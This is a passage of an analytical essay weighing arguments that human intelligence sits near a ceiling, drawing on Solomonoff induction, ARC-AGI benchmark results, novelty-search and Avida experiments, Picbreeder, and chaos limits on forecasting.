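In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a critical reply to Chollet, Alex Towell takes the optimum to be Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The learner treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. As in Legg and Hutter's formula, each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. As observations arrive, the learner discards every program whose output contradicts them and predicts the outcome with the most weight among the remaining programs.

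Suppose the numbers 2, 4 and 8 appear. One program doubles the number each time and predicts 16. Another calculates n² − n + 2 for the nth number, which also gives 2, 4 and 8, but predicts 14. If the doubling program is five bits shorter, it has 32 times the weight, so the learner gives 16 a much higher probability than 14. If 14 appears instead, the learner rules out the doubling program permanently.

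Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates a stream of noughts and ones, and a learner like this always guesses the digit with more weight behind it. The learner will make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the stream continues. Whenever it guesses wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong digit, and the learner discards that weight. The true program is never discarded, and it started with 2^(−1,000) of the total weight, so the remaining weight can be halved at most 1,000 times.

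No machine can carry out the full method, because some programs run forever without producing the next digit, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. Even a rough version is infeasible by brute force, since there are 2^1,000 programs of 1,000 bits. A real learner can consider only a tiny fraction of the possible hypotheses, and how well it learns depends on how many it can consider and how well it chooses them.

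Learning efficiency is hard to separate from speed and memory, although Chollet does so. A scientist who can check a billion hypotheses against each measurement should need fewer measurements than one who can check three. If extra computation improves learning efficiency, the best possible machine would learn more efficiently than the best possible brain. People could then be near the limit for brains and still far below the limit for machines.

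### How anyone could tell that people are near the limit

Nobody can calculate how quickly an ideal learner would master physics or law, so we can't directly measure how far people fall short. The usual evidence that people are close to ideal is that they learn from much less data than AI does. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. The leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), or between 50,000 and about a million times as much. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if we include the teenager's sixteen years of growing up, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data to train their cars.

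Dwarkesh Patel argues that evolution could not have given us as much knowledge before birth as the largest models hold, because the human genome is only about 3 gigabytes and those models take up terabytes. Evolution could still have given us a good way of learning. Larger models need less data, but according to Patel, even an infinitely large one would reduce the amount needed by only a factor of about ten.

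These figures show that present AI learns inefficiently, but comparing people with a worse learner can't show whether people learn almost as well as possible.

A better test is to give people a problem so simple that we can calculate the ideal answer. The psychologist Ward Edwards described such a test in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968). One bag contains 70 per cent red poker chips and 30 per cent blue, and another contains the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws a chip from it twelve times, putting the chip back each time. Eight draws are red and four are blue. An ideal reasoner would be 97 per cent sure that the bag was mostly red, but most people say between 70 and 80 per cent. Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as they should after one.

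On this task, then, people get only a fifth to a half of the value from each observation. They do much better with their senses. Marc Ernst and Martin Banks (2002) asked people to judge the height of a ridge by sight and touch together, and found that they combined the two in almost exactly the statistically ideal way. This fits the view that evolution has had much longer to improve perception than abstract thought. We can't infer much from either experiment about learning a science, though, because the experimenters supplied the hypotheses, and in science the hard part is often thinking of the right one.

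The patent figures for mathematically precocious people are also some evidence against Chollet's view, because they don't level off near the top. But patents depend on many things besides learning efficiency.

### Which problems the limit applies to

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning in the 1990s, shows that no learner is best at everything. Suppose each of eight berries is either safe or poisonous, and a learner knows which of the first seven are safe. Two patterns fit that knowledge, one where the eighth berry is safe and one where it is poisonous. If every pattern is equally likely, no method can predict the eighth berry better than a coin toss, so a genius does no better than a random guesser when averaged over all possible patterns.

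A learner can beat chance only by assuming that some patterns are more likely than others, and its assumptions have to suit the problems it meets. Even Solomonoff induction assumes that simpler patterns are more likely, and which patterns count as simple depends partly on the programming language used to describe them.

Chollet accepts the theorem. Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) quotes an essay in which he used it to argue that no intelligence is truly general. In his 2019 paper he therefore measured intelligence only over tasks that matter to people, and gave examples of how specialised we are. People quickly find close to the shortest route through a few points on a page, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest point. They are good at packing shapes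 in two dimensions, much worse in three, and almost unable to do it in four.

Towell concludes that human intelligence is close to ideal only on the kinds of problem that evolution tested, and that the theorem guarantees it falls short on others. The theorem guarantees less than he suggests, because almost all the patterns it averages over are pure noise, which nobody will ever need to learn. It therefore doesn't show that people are bad at any particular real problem. But it does narrow Chollet's claim. People might be nearly ideal at learning the things they have always had to learn, and still be poor at learning to design proteins or computer chips. Many of the tasks on which people fear a superintelligence are closer to chip design.

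In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and worse than people in others, and sometimes to combine brilliant insight with surprising errors in the same domain. If they are right, the image of intelligence as a ball is as misleading as the image of it as a tower, because both treat intelligence as a single quality to improve.

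### Working memory and tools

Chollet's claim that tools give people most of a machine's advantages is also open to doubt. In 2019 he listed multiplying 10-digit numbers and planning more than a few years ahead among the problems human intellect is not adapted for. He added that working together or using external resources could extend people's range only incrementally.

Towell's objection is about working memory, traditionally estimated to hold about seven items. A person can write 500 variables in a notebook and look up any of them, but can consider only a few at a time when working out how they relate. Suppose half the population carries each of ten genes, independently of the others, and a disease affects exactly the people who carry an odd number of them. Someone who studied any nine of the genes would find no connection with the disease, because the tenth is as likely to make the total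 odd as even. Although anyone who knows the rule can apply it with pencil and paper, nobody could discover it by comparing a few genes at a time.

His real example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. Many of these blocks affect each other at once, and biologists with powerful computers had failed to solve the problem for decades. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is a tool that people built, trained on shapes they had measured, and now use much as they use a calculator. But if human ability includes everything that people can build, it also includes any superintelligence they build, and we can no longer learn anything about AI from the claim that people are near the limit.

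AlphaFold also shows that a system can get excellent results with a poor conversion ratio. It learned from about 170,000 known structures and cannot do unrelated tasks. By Chollet's definition it has very little intelligence, yet it predicts protein shapes far better than any unaided expert. Headroom depends on the skill a system ends up with, which can come from efficient learning or from an enormous amount of experience. So even if Chollet is right about the ratio, there could still be a lot of headroom on most tasks.

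### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) is about what people can understand rather than how efficiently they learn. A computer needs only a few basic operations to be universal, meaning that with enough time and memory it can run any program that any other computer can. A home computer from 1982 with unlimited storage could, very slowly, run all of today's software. Deutsch thinks that people are universal in a similar way, because they can create explanations, and that they could eventually grasp any explanation that another mind could.

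The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that computers can provide whatever speed or memory we lack. If Rees means that we lack something no amount of speed or memory could provide, Deutsch thinks this amounts to claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which he rejects as a belief in the supernatural.

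Deutsch's argument is weak where it infers that people can understand any explanation from the fact that they can carry out any computation. A patient person could work through a chess program with pencil and paper and play brilliant moves without any idea why they were good. The best evidence for Deutsch's claim is that people have come to understand things that evolution did not prepare them for, such as quantum theory. This is impressive, but if there were explanations that no person could think of, we would not expect to know about them.

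Even if Deutsch is right, his claim puts no limit on how long understanding might take. One modern AI chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a person doing one operation a second without stopping would need more than 30 million years to repeat one second of its work. Deutsch's claim allows the person to use a computer, but understanding the results also takes time. Being able to understand something in a century would hardly help people if a rival could understand it in an afternoon.

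### What Chollet's own tests show

Chollet's 2019 paper included a test of efficient learning, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which the ARC Prize Foundation now runs under the name ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Callum Hackett's *The biggest mistake in AI research* describes one where the solver copies all the pink squares and adds a yellow one wherever it would complete a two-by-two block. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that Chollet believes people are born with, such as a grasp of objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

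Towell cites a human score of about 85 per cent and says that AI scores significantly lower, but the claim about AI is out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5 per cent on the original test. In 2025 the foundation introduced a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on which people averaged about 60 per cent and the leading models at first scored less than 5 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 per cent on this version in February 2026. But in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, Chollet describes the original test as the most basic possible check, and says that a system that passes it has some fluid intelligence but is not necessarily close to the human level.

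ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency more directly. Its 135 games have no instructions, rules or stated goals, according to Envisioning's *Ghost Writer in the Machine* (2026). To score an AI on each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a person needed on a first attempt by the number the AI took, then squares the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. At launch, the person used for comparison was the second-best human player. An AI gets little or no extra credit for needing fewer actions than that person.

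People can solve all of the games, but the best AI scored only 0.5 per cent at the launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. That score could mean that Astra took about 26 per cent more actions than the human players on every level, or that it matched them on most levels and failed the rest. With a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. Better handling of memory apparently made the model learn much more efficiently, which is a further reason to doubt that memory and the conversion ratio are separate.

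A score near 100 per cent shows that a machine can learn an unfamiliar game in about as few actions as a capable person, but not whether that person was close to the optimum, because the scoring largely hides any performance better than theirs. The raw action counts would be more informative. If machines came to need only half as many actions as the best people, Chollet would be wrong about people being near the limit, at least for these games. If successive models kept improving at everything else but levelled off at the human count, that would support his view.

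ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out what a model learned before it started playing. In Chollet's formula, prior knowledge and experience both lower the intelligence score, so a model that needed trillions of words of training could match people on ARC-AGI-3 and still have a much worse conversion ratio. Hackett raises Goodhart's law, which says that measures tend to become less reliable once people aim for them. Developers can raise a model's ARC-AGI-3 score by training it on similar games, without making it better at learning in general.

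### Millions of fast copies

Even if Chollet is right that no machine will ever learn from experience much more efficiently than the best people do, machines might still make scientific progress faster than people. Windows on Theory's *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a reply to an earlier essay of Chollet's, agrees that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals greatly influenced history. But it points out that people have made a lot of scientific progress over 200,000 years, and that a larger, faster simulated population would make progress sooner, even if its members had only average ability.

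A million copies of one expert, running at ten times human speed day and night, would do as much thinking as about 42 million people working 40 hours a week. UNESCO counted just under nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018.

Copying also makes inefficient learning much less of a handicap. A model trained on 20 trillion words has taken in as much language as 100,000 people do by adulthood. If a million copies share what it learned, that is 20 million words per copy, a tenth of what one person takes in. Dwarkesh makes a similar point about office work, where companies can spread the cost of training a model over billions of uses.

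One possible answer, from Chollet's earlier essay, is that science has advanced at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. If so, adding millions of artificial experts might speed up discovery far less than proportionally. But this argument concerns how quickly research becomes harder, and has little bearing on work people already know how to do. A company with a million tireless experts could write more software, fight more lawsuits and study more markets than any rival that had to hire people, even if none of those experts were cleverer than the best person in the field.

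## The case that discovery depends on stepping stones

Stanley and the computer scientist Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that nobody can plan a route to a distant discovery, which would make search the limit rather than learning. If they are right, a million tireless AI experts could explore more than people can, but they would still have to find such discoveries by exploring. The argument grew out of experiments with small evolving programs, and much of the evidence for it still comes from such experiments.

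### Why aiming at a distant goal can fail

To have a computer search for a good design, programmers usually write an objective function, a formula that scores each candidate by how close it comes to the goal. The program keeps the candidates with the highest scores, makes varied copies of them and scores those. This works well as long as each step towards the goal raises the score.

Sometimes a step needed to reach an objective lowers the score used to measure progress towards it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. To get free, one has to push the fingers further in first, even though pulling them apart, which gets nowhere, seems more direct. The push is a stepping stone, but a program that scored each move by how far the fingers had come out would reject it every time. An objective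 is deceptive when its measure of progress leads the search into dead ends like this.

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley claim that more ambitious objectives are likely to be more deceptive, with scores that reveal less about which way to go. An engineer who wants a slightly faster bicycle can time each new version and keep the fastest. Stanley's example of a much more ambitious objective is human intelligence. Early flatworms had bodies with matching left and right halves, and the animals that later evolved large brains inherited this plan. But an intelligence test would have shown no progress in the flatworms, so a breeder selecting for intelligence would have had no reason to keep them.

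In his debate with Shapira, Stanley accepted that aiming at an objective works when it is modest, meaning that the stepping stones it needs are already in place. With an ambitious objective, some of the stepping stones are missing, and people who aim straight at it never look into the things that would have supplied them.

The distinction between modest and ambitious goals can become circular, since one could relabel as "modest" any goal that somebody reached by planning. Avoiding that requires estimating the number of missing steps before anyone starts. The distinction also depends on how far ahead the searcher can see. A goal three unfamiliar steps away is ambitious for someone who can see one step ahead, but might be modest for someone who can see four. So Stanley's theory implies little headroom only if foresight can't get much better than human foresight.

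### Survival as a constraint on evolution

Stanley and Lehman propose open-ended search instead, which has no fixed goal and keeps whatever is new or interesting so that later discoveries can build on it. Their main example is natural evolution, which Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) describe in *Open-endedness* as a single run of one algorithm that produced photosynthesis, bird flight and human intelligence, none of which was a target at the start.

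Stanley prefers to call survival and reproduction a constraint on evolution rather than its objective. He defines an objective as something one hasn't achieved yet, and the first cell already survived and reproduced. Every later organism had to do the same, but within that limit life could spread in any direction. He granted to Shapira that some optimisation happens, as when a patch of light-sensitive cells becomes more sensitive over the generations. But he doesn't think this explains the variety of life, because bacteria outnumber us and have more offspring, so people are no improvement by that measure.

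The line between a constraint and an objective is less sharp than Stanley suggests. Surviving among today's predators is harder than surviving in an empty sea, so the constraint tightens over time and pushes species to improve, much as an objective would. Lehman and Stanley also admit that biologists dispute how far selection explains the growth of complexity, and that there is no evidence that evolution explicitly seeks novelty. But Stanley's main point still holds, because the flatworms' body plan did not persist on account of its usefulness to brains that evolved hundreds of millions of years later.

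When Stanley and colleagues wrote in 2017, nobody had reproduced this kind of creativity in a computer. They conceded that even programs designed for endless variety soon stopped producing anything new. The experiments therefore test parts of the theory on small problems, and the large-scale examples are still evolution and human civilisation.

### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley introduced their best-known algorithm, novelty search, in a 2008 conference paper. The algorithm removes the objective and rewards candidates for being different from earlier ones.

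The programmer first decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, this could be the point where it stops. The program then compares each new candidate with the rest of the current population and with an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual in their time. Its novelty is its average distance from the k most similar ones:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × (sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours)

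Suppose robots drive along a corridor, k is 2, and earlier robots stopped at 1, 2, 3 and 9 metres. A new robot that stops at 2.5 metres is half a metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.5. One that stops at 6 metres is three metres from each of its two, so its novelty is 3. The program therefore ranks the second robot higher as a parent, even if the goal is at 2.6 metres. Robots above a set level of novelty go into the archive, the most novel ones reproduce with small random changes, and the cycle repeats. The program checks whether any robot has reached the goal only to decide when to stop.

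This differs from wandering at random because the archive records where the search has been and discourages it from going back. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a two-legged robot learning to walk. At first it gets credit for falling over in a new way. Once it has used up the easy ways of falling, the simplest way to do something new is to stay upright a little longer. An objective that rewarded distance might instead favour the robot that fell furthest forward, which is a poor first step towards walking.

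In their experiments, Lehman and Stanley combined novelty search with NEAT, an algorithm that evolves neural networks (programs made of simple connected units). NEAT starts with very small networks and gradually adds units and connections, so the search tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones.

### Mazes and walking robots

For the 2011 paper, Lehman and Stanley evolved simulated robots that could sense nearby walls and the rough direction of a goal. Direct optimisation gave robots higher scores the closer they finished to the goal in a straight line. Novelty search gave them higher scores the farther they finished from other robots' final positions. Everything else was the same, and each run could test up to 250,000 robots. As a check, a third version chose parents at random.

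| Test | Novelty search | Direct optimisation | Random choice of parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | solved in 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |
| Two-legged robot, average distance in 15 seconds | 4.04 metres | 2.88 metres | not reported |

The hard maze has dead ends that come close to the goal, and a robot has to move well away from the goal to find the real route. Direct optimisation kept the robots that were stuck in the dead ends, and did no better than choosing parents at random. Lehman and Stanley report three successes for direct optimisation in one place and four in another, but the discrepancy doesn't affect this result. In the medium maze, direct optimisation and novelty search always succeeded, but direct optimisation needed about 56,000 robots on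 average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search.

The walking test had no finishing line, so the methods were compared by how far their robots walked, over 50 runs of each. The best robot from novelty search covered 13.7 metres and the best from direct optimisation 6.8. More than 40 per cent of the direct runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, while 80 per cent of the novelty runs found a repeating stride. Novelty search was less successful here than in the hard maze. Its robots were still slow, averaging four metres in 15 seconds, which was only about 40 per cent further than the average for direct optimisation.

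Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It does not tend to refine a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using it to find rough solutions and then using an objective to refine them. They argue that the objective caused the failures, because the same algorithm, NEAT, almost never solved the hard maze with an objective but almost always solved it without one.

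This result also poses a problem for anyone who doubts that a superintelligence would be a powerful optimiser. The experimenters wanted to get a robot through the maze, and they succeeded far more often with novelty search. A machine with the same goal could use the same method. Yudkowsky's definition counts only results, so by that definition the machine would be a better optimiser if it stopped pursuing its goal directly when novelty search was more likely to reach it.

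### Digital organisms

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested how much intermediate steps matter. They used Avida, a software world in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for the energy to run. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions that could only copy themselves. A program earned extra energy for evolving the ability to perform any of nine logical operations, and harder operations earned more. The simplest doubled the program's energy, while the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 0s and 1s and marks every position where they agree.

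When all nine operations earned energy, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When Lenski and colleagues withdrew the reward for one or two simpler operations, it evolved in 124 of 360. When only EQU earned energy, it evolved in none of 50, even though those populations tested an average of about 21 million different programs each, compared with 12 million when all nine operations earned energy. There are more than 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions, and without rewards for simpler operations, the populations had almost nothing to guide their search.

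Some of the stepping stones made programs worse at first. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, a mutation disabled one of the simple operations and cut the program's expected rate of reproduction by more than half. The next mutation in that line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, which showed that EQU depended on it. The same was true in three of the 23 successful populations. Removing every program that did worse than its parent would have eliminated all three lines.

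However, the experiment supports only part of Stanley and Lehman's case. The programs competed on performance throughout, and nothing rewarded novelty. The result depended on rewards for simpler operations, which the researchers had designed. Lenski and colleagues answer the charge that they "stacked the deck" by saying that evolutionary theory requires useful simpler functions. That is a good answer about evolution, but for an inventor the experiment suggests that a goal can work if someone also rewards the right intermediate steps. Lehman and Stanley object to this kind of graded training because, they say, nobody knows in advance which steps to reward when the goal is ambitious.

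The populations also took many different routes to EQU, which appeared after anywhere from 51 to 721 changed generations. Whichever one or two simpler operations the researchers stopped rewarding, at least one of the ten populations they tested still evolved EQU. Planning therefore looks less hopeless here than it does for the skull in the next experiment, since a planner would need to find only one of many workable routes.

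### Pictures that nobody set out to breed

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures much as others breed dogs. It showed a user 15 images, the user picked the most appealing as parents, and the site produced 15 variations on them. Users could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counted over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 images after seven years. Almost all the pictures such a system could produce are shapeless blobs, but the users found butterflies, cars, apples and a widely shown skull.

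A small neural network generates each picture by taking the position of each point and returning its colour. The software, again based on NEAT, bred these networks by making random changes to them. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, traced the skull back through 74 generations of ancestors, including pictures that resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users had kept these because they liked them, and had no reason to think that a dish would lead to a skull.

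Woolley and Stanley then took six pictures from the site and made each a target for the same software. A program now chose the parents by how well they matched the target. The search reproduced the simpler pictures, but with much larger networks than the originals, and failed on the more complex ones. They argue that the software isn't to blame, because it had already produced all six pictures when no one was aiming for them.

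This comparison is flawed because the experimenters chose targets that had already turned up. Suppose pictures can look like 10,000 kinds of thing, all equally common. A user who would welcome any of them has 10,000 times as many acceptable pictures as a user who insists on a skull. So part of the advantage of having no target is just that it's easier to find something good than to find one particular thing. The maze experiments don't have this flaw, because Lehman and Stanley fixed the goal before either search began.

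Replacing the users with a score that compares pictures point by point removed their freedom, but also their ability to see that a vague oval with two spots could become a face. However, Woolley and Stanley report that people who set out to breed a flower or a butterfly on Picbreeder usually failed, while newcomers without such a goal often found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations. This suggests that a target hinders discovery even when a person chooses the pictures, though the evidence comes from experience of running the site, not from a controlled trial.

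### Two networks that draw the same skull

Stanley and Lehman returned to the skull in a 2025 paper with Kumar, Clune and colleagues, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. It argues that the route to a discovery also affects what one can do with it afterwards. The team rebuilt the Picbreeder skull network in a standard layered form and made a second network with the same layout but random connection strengths. They trained the second network in the usual way, repeatedly adjusting all the strengths a little to reduce the error, until it drew the same skull.

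These networks are simple enough that the team could draw a picture of what each unit does. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units handle the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained copy, the two halves of the skull don't match until the last layer, and the layers before it look like a disorderly patchwork.

Kumar and colleagues next varied single connection strengths in each network. In the bred network, varying one opens and closes the skull's mouth and varying another makes an eye wink, and the picture is still a skull. In the trained copy, every such change distorts the image. They call the copy's internal structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that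 should be independent. They compare it to badly written software with the same logic pasted into many places.

They attribute this to the order of learning. The skull's ancestors had become symmetrical by about the 36th generation, and looked like a face before they looked like a skull, so each later feature could build on an organised base. The copy was trained directly on the finished picture, without these earlier stages.

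If large AI models have the same fault, they could match people on everything in their training data and still be bad at going beyond it. Kumar and colleagues expect the fault to be worst at the edge of knowledge, where there is least data to correct it. AI trained in the usual way might therefore level off near what people already know. This would not limit other kinds of machine, and the team suggest that more open-ended training might avoid the problem.

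The evidence that large models have this fault is thin. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed three times out of three to add up chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got such sums right. Kumar and colleagues say this might mean that GPT-4 had learned one general way of adding, or only that it had seen enough examples to cover the gaps. In 2025 an OpenAI image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's hand with one. A few failed prompts on particular models can't show whether the fault persists as models improve.

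The skull is also an easy case for the theory. The copy learned from a single picture, which gave it no reason to treat symmetry as more than a coincidence, and Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on many skulls might discover symmetry by itself. Testing the networks by changing one connection also favours the bred network. People had chosen among random variations for 74 generations, so the surviving lines were ones where random changes tended to give good pictures, and nothing had prepared the copy for such changes. The team see this adaptability as what open-ended search is good for. But a large model learns new things through further training, not random changes, so a more informative test would be to train both networks to draw a new face and see which needed fewer steps.

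*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes a more general form of the problem, in which two systems agree on all observed data but disagree about what would happen after an intervention. An inventor mostly needs to know what would happen if something were different, so such a disagreement could matter a lot for discovery even when ordinary tests can't detect it.

### How much guidance novelty needs

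Novelty search nearly always solved the hard maze, but when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, it succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. The walls had forced a robot to learn to get round obstacles in order to end up somewhere new. Once they were gone, it could get full credit for novelty by driving a little further into the empty space outside. This shows that a search for novelty alone can wander indefinitely. It isn't a reason to go back to optimising directly for the objective, which had only two successes in the altered maze.

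The number of possible behaviours mattered less than one might expect. In another version, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its position at 200 moments instead of only at the end, so robots could differ in 400 numbers. Novelty search still solved the walled maze without any significant loss of performance. Its success seems to depend on whether doing something new takes skill. In most of science and engineering it doesn't, since anyone can write down a theory that nobody has proposed, and almost all such theories are worthless.

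Stanley and Lehman deal with this in two ways. The first is to set a minimal criterion that a candidate has to meet before its novelty counts, just as an organism has to survive. The second is to look for what is interesting and not merely new. Stanley told Shapira that scientists don't try things at random, because they know enough to see that a technology has unusual properties worth exploring, even if they can't tell where it will lead. He accepts that what counts as interesting is subjective, but thinks people largely agree on it.

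But if a sense of what is interesting keeps exploration from wandering, it partly serves as foresight. Experienced scientists presumably find some results interesting because similar results have led to discoveries before. A mind with better judgement about which results are worth pursuing would waste less time on dead ends. Stanley's remedy for wandering therefore leaves room for a much better explorer than people, which fits his view that a superintelligence would have "mastered divergence".

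The programmer may also give novelty search a hint by choosing how to describe behaviour. Lehman and Stanley described a robot by where it stopped, and the task was to reach a particular place. If they had counted its left turns instead, robots could have kept scoring for novelty without getting any nearer to the goal. They tested one bad description, which treated all robots at the same distance from the goal as identical, and novelty search then solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

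Lehman and Stanley reply that the comparison was fair, because both methods used only the robot's final position, and that the description of its behaviour can be very crude. Novelty search still worked when they divided the maze into just 16 squares and ignored any difference within a square, although it took about three times as long. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, since knowing that position matters is a much smaller hint than knowing the way out. For a problem like curing a disease, though, nobody knows which differences between two treatments matter, and working that out may be a large part of the problem. Lehman and Stanley also say that novelty search may not suit tasks such as classifying images, where nothing in the task limits what counts as a new behaviour.

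### Searchers that understand the problem

None of the programs in these experiments understood what it was searching for. Direct optimisation failed in the hard maze because it measured distance in a straight line, through the walls. If it had measured the distance left to travel along the corridors, progress along the true route would have raised the score and the dead ends would no longer have scored well. The goal was reachable, so the fault was in the measure of progress. A person looking at a plan of the maze would see this in a few seconds.

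Lehman and Stanley anticipate this objection. They say that to write a good measure for a hard problem, one would already have to know the stepping stones. They add that researchers have tried many ways of making direct optimisation less easily trapped, and that NEAT already uses one of them, protecting unusual candidates from competition. In their view, such methods only try to extract more information from the score, so they can't help if the score contains none. This is convincing for programs that have access only to the score, but people use other information, including theories about why things work, and a superintelligence would too.

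In Avida, the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU tested about a billion programs between them without success, but Lenski and colleagues wrote a working EQU program by hand, in 19 instructions. They relied on their understanding of logic and of what each instruction did, since there are nearly 10^27 possible programs of that length, too many to try one by one. Their task was a little easier, because their program didn't also have to copy itself, but they still used intelligence to reach directly what blind search could reach only through intermediate steps.

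Stanley could answer that EQU was a modest objective for Lenski and his colleagues because earlier logicians and programmers had already found the stepping stones. That seems right. Stanley told Shapira that a superintelligence would form better hypotheses than we do, but would still have to test them and proceed gradually. He said you can tell what will lead to what "only when you're very close." But a superintelligence, like Lenski's team, would start with everything people have already discovered, so what matters is how many further steps it could foresee.

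Suppose a discovery needs a chain of intermediate finds, and a planner must choose them all without testing any. A planner who is right about each step 90 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of getting ten steps right, and about half of 1 per cent for 50 steps. A planner who is right 99 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance with ten steps and a 61 per cent chance with 50. Making a tenth as many mistakes therefore lets a planner go about ten times as far with the same chance of success. Some goals are still out of reach, since with 500 steps even the better planner succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time.

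On these assumptions, Stanley is right that every mind has a horizon beyond which planning fails, but this doesn't mean ours is close to the furthest possible. To establish that, he would need to show that foresight stops improving at about the human level. The experiments can't show this, because their programs had no foresight, and Lehman and Stanley never varied how much a searcher understood about its problem.

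## The case that the world itself sets the ceiling

Chaos theory offers a reason why every mind's foresight is limited. Some predictions need information that nobody can collect, and greater intelligence can't replace that information. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson developed this argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

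Heninger and Johnson let their imagined machine have as much thinking power and memory as one likes, and assume only that it obeys the laws of physics. They argue against an idea of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every particle and could therefore calculate the whole future. Even if the laws of nature fix the future, such an intellect would need exact measurements, and no instrument provides them. Heninger and Johnson expect plenty of headroom on many tasks, but argue that on some others the ceiling is low for people and machines alike.

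### How much time better measurements buy

Errors in a forecast of a chaotic system keep doubling until the forecast is worthless. Call the starting error e, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate E, and the doubling time d. After t days the error is e × 2^(t/d). The forecast fails when this reaches E, so the horizon T is

T = d × log₂(E ÷ e)

Dividing the starting error by 1,000 extends the horizon by about ten doubling times (d × log₂ 1,000). If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about twenty days, and another thousandfold improvement adds another twenty. Forecasting a further year ahead would require measurements about 10^55 times more precise. Heninger and Johnson call these "logarithmic returns".

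Mistakes in the equations, rounding errors and outside disturbances the forecaster left out all grow in the same way. A better mind could reduce some of them and extract more information from the same instruments. But each halving of the total error would still extend the forecast by only one doubling time.

How much chaos limits prediction depends on how quickly errors grow. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, but an error in predicting them takes about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

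### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works through a case where errors grow very quickly. He simplifies the game to a ball bouncing without friction between three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and separated by a gap L of 5 centimetres.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance x when it reaches a disc. Because the disc is curved, the surface the ball hits is tilted at least x/R from the angle the player expected. Reflection doubles that angle, so the ball leaves at least 2x/R off course. After crossing the gap, it is at least 2L/R times x from its expected path, which is five times the original error. An error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disc, so the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next one.

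A player who could aim to within a tenth of a millimetre would foresee about three bounces. A player a million times more accurate would foresee about twelve, which is a real advantage but a small one for so much extra precision.

Heninger says quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from placing the ball to within less than the width of an atom. This overstates the quantum limit, which is much less restrictive for heavy objects. For an 80-gram ball that takes a twentieth of a second to cross the gap, quantum theory allows an accuracy of about 10^−17 metres, ten million times finer than an atom. Even if anyone could make a ball and discs that smooth, the limit would rise only from 12 bounces to about 22, so his conclusion hardly changes.

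### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

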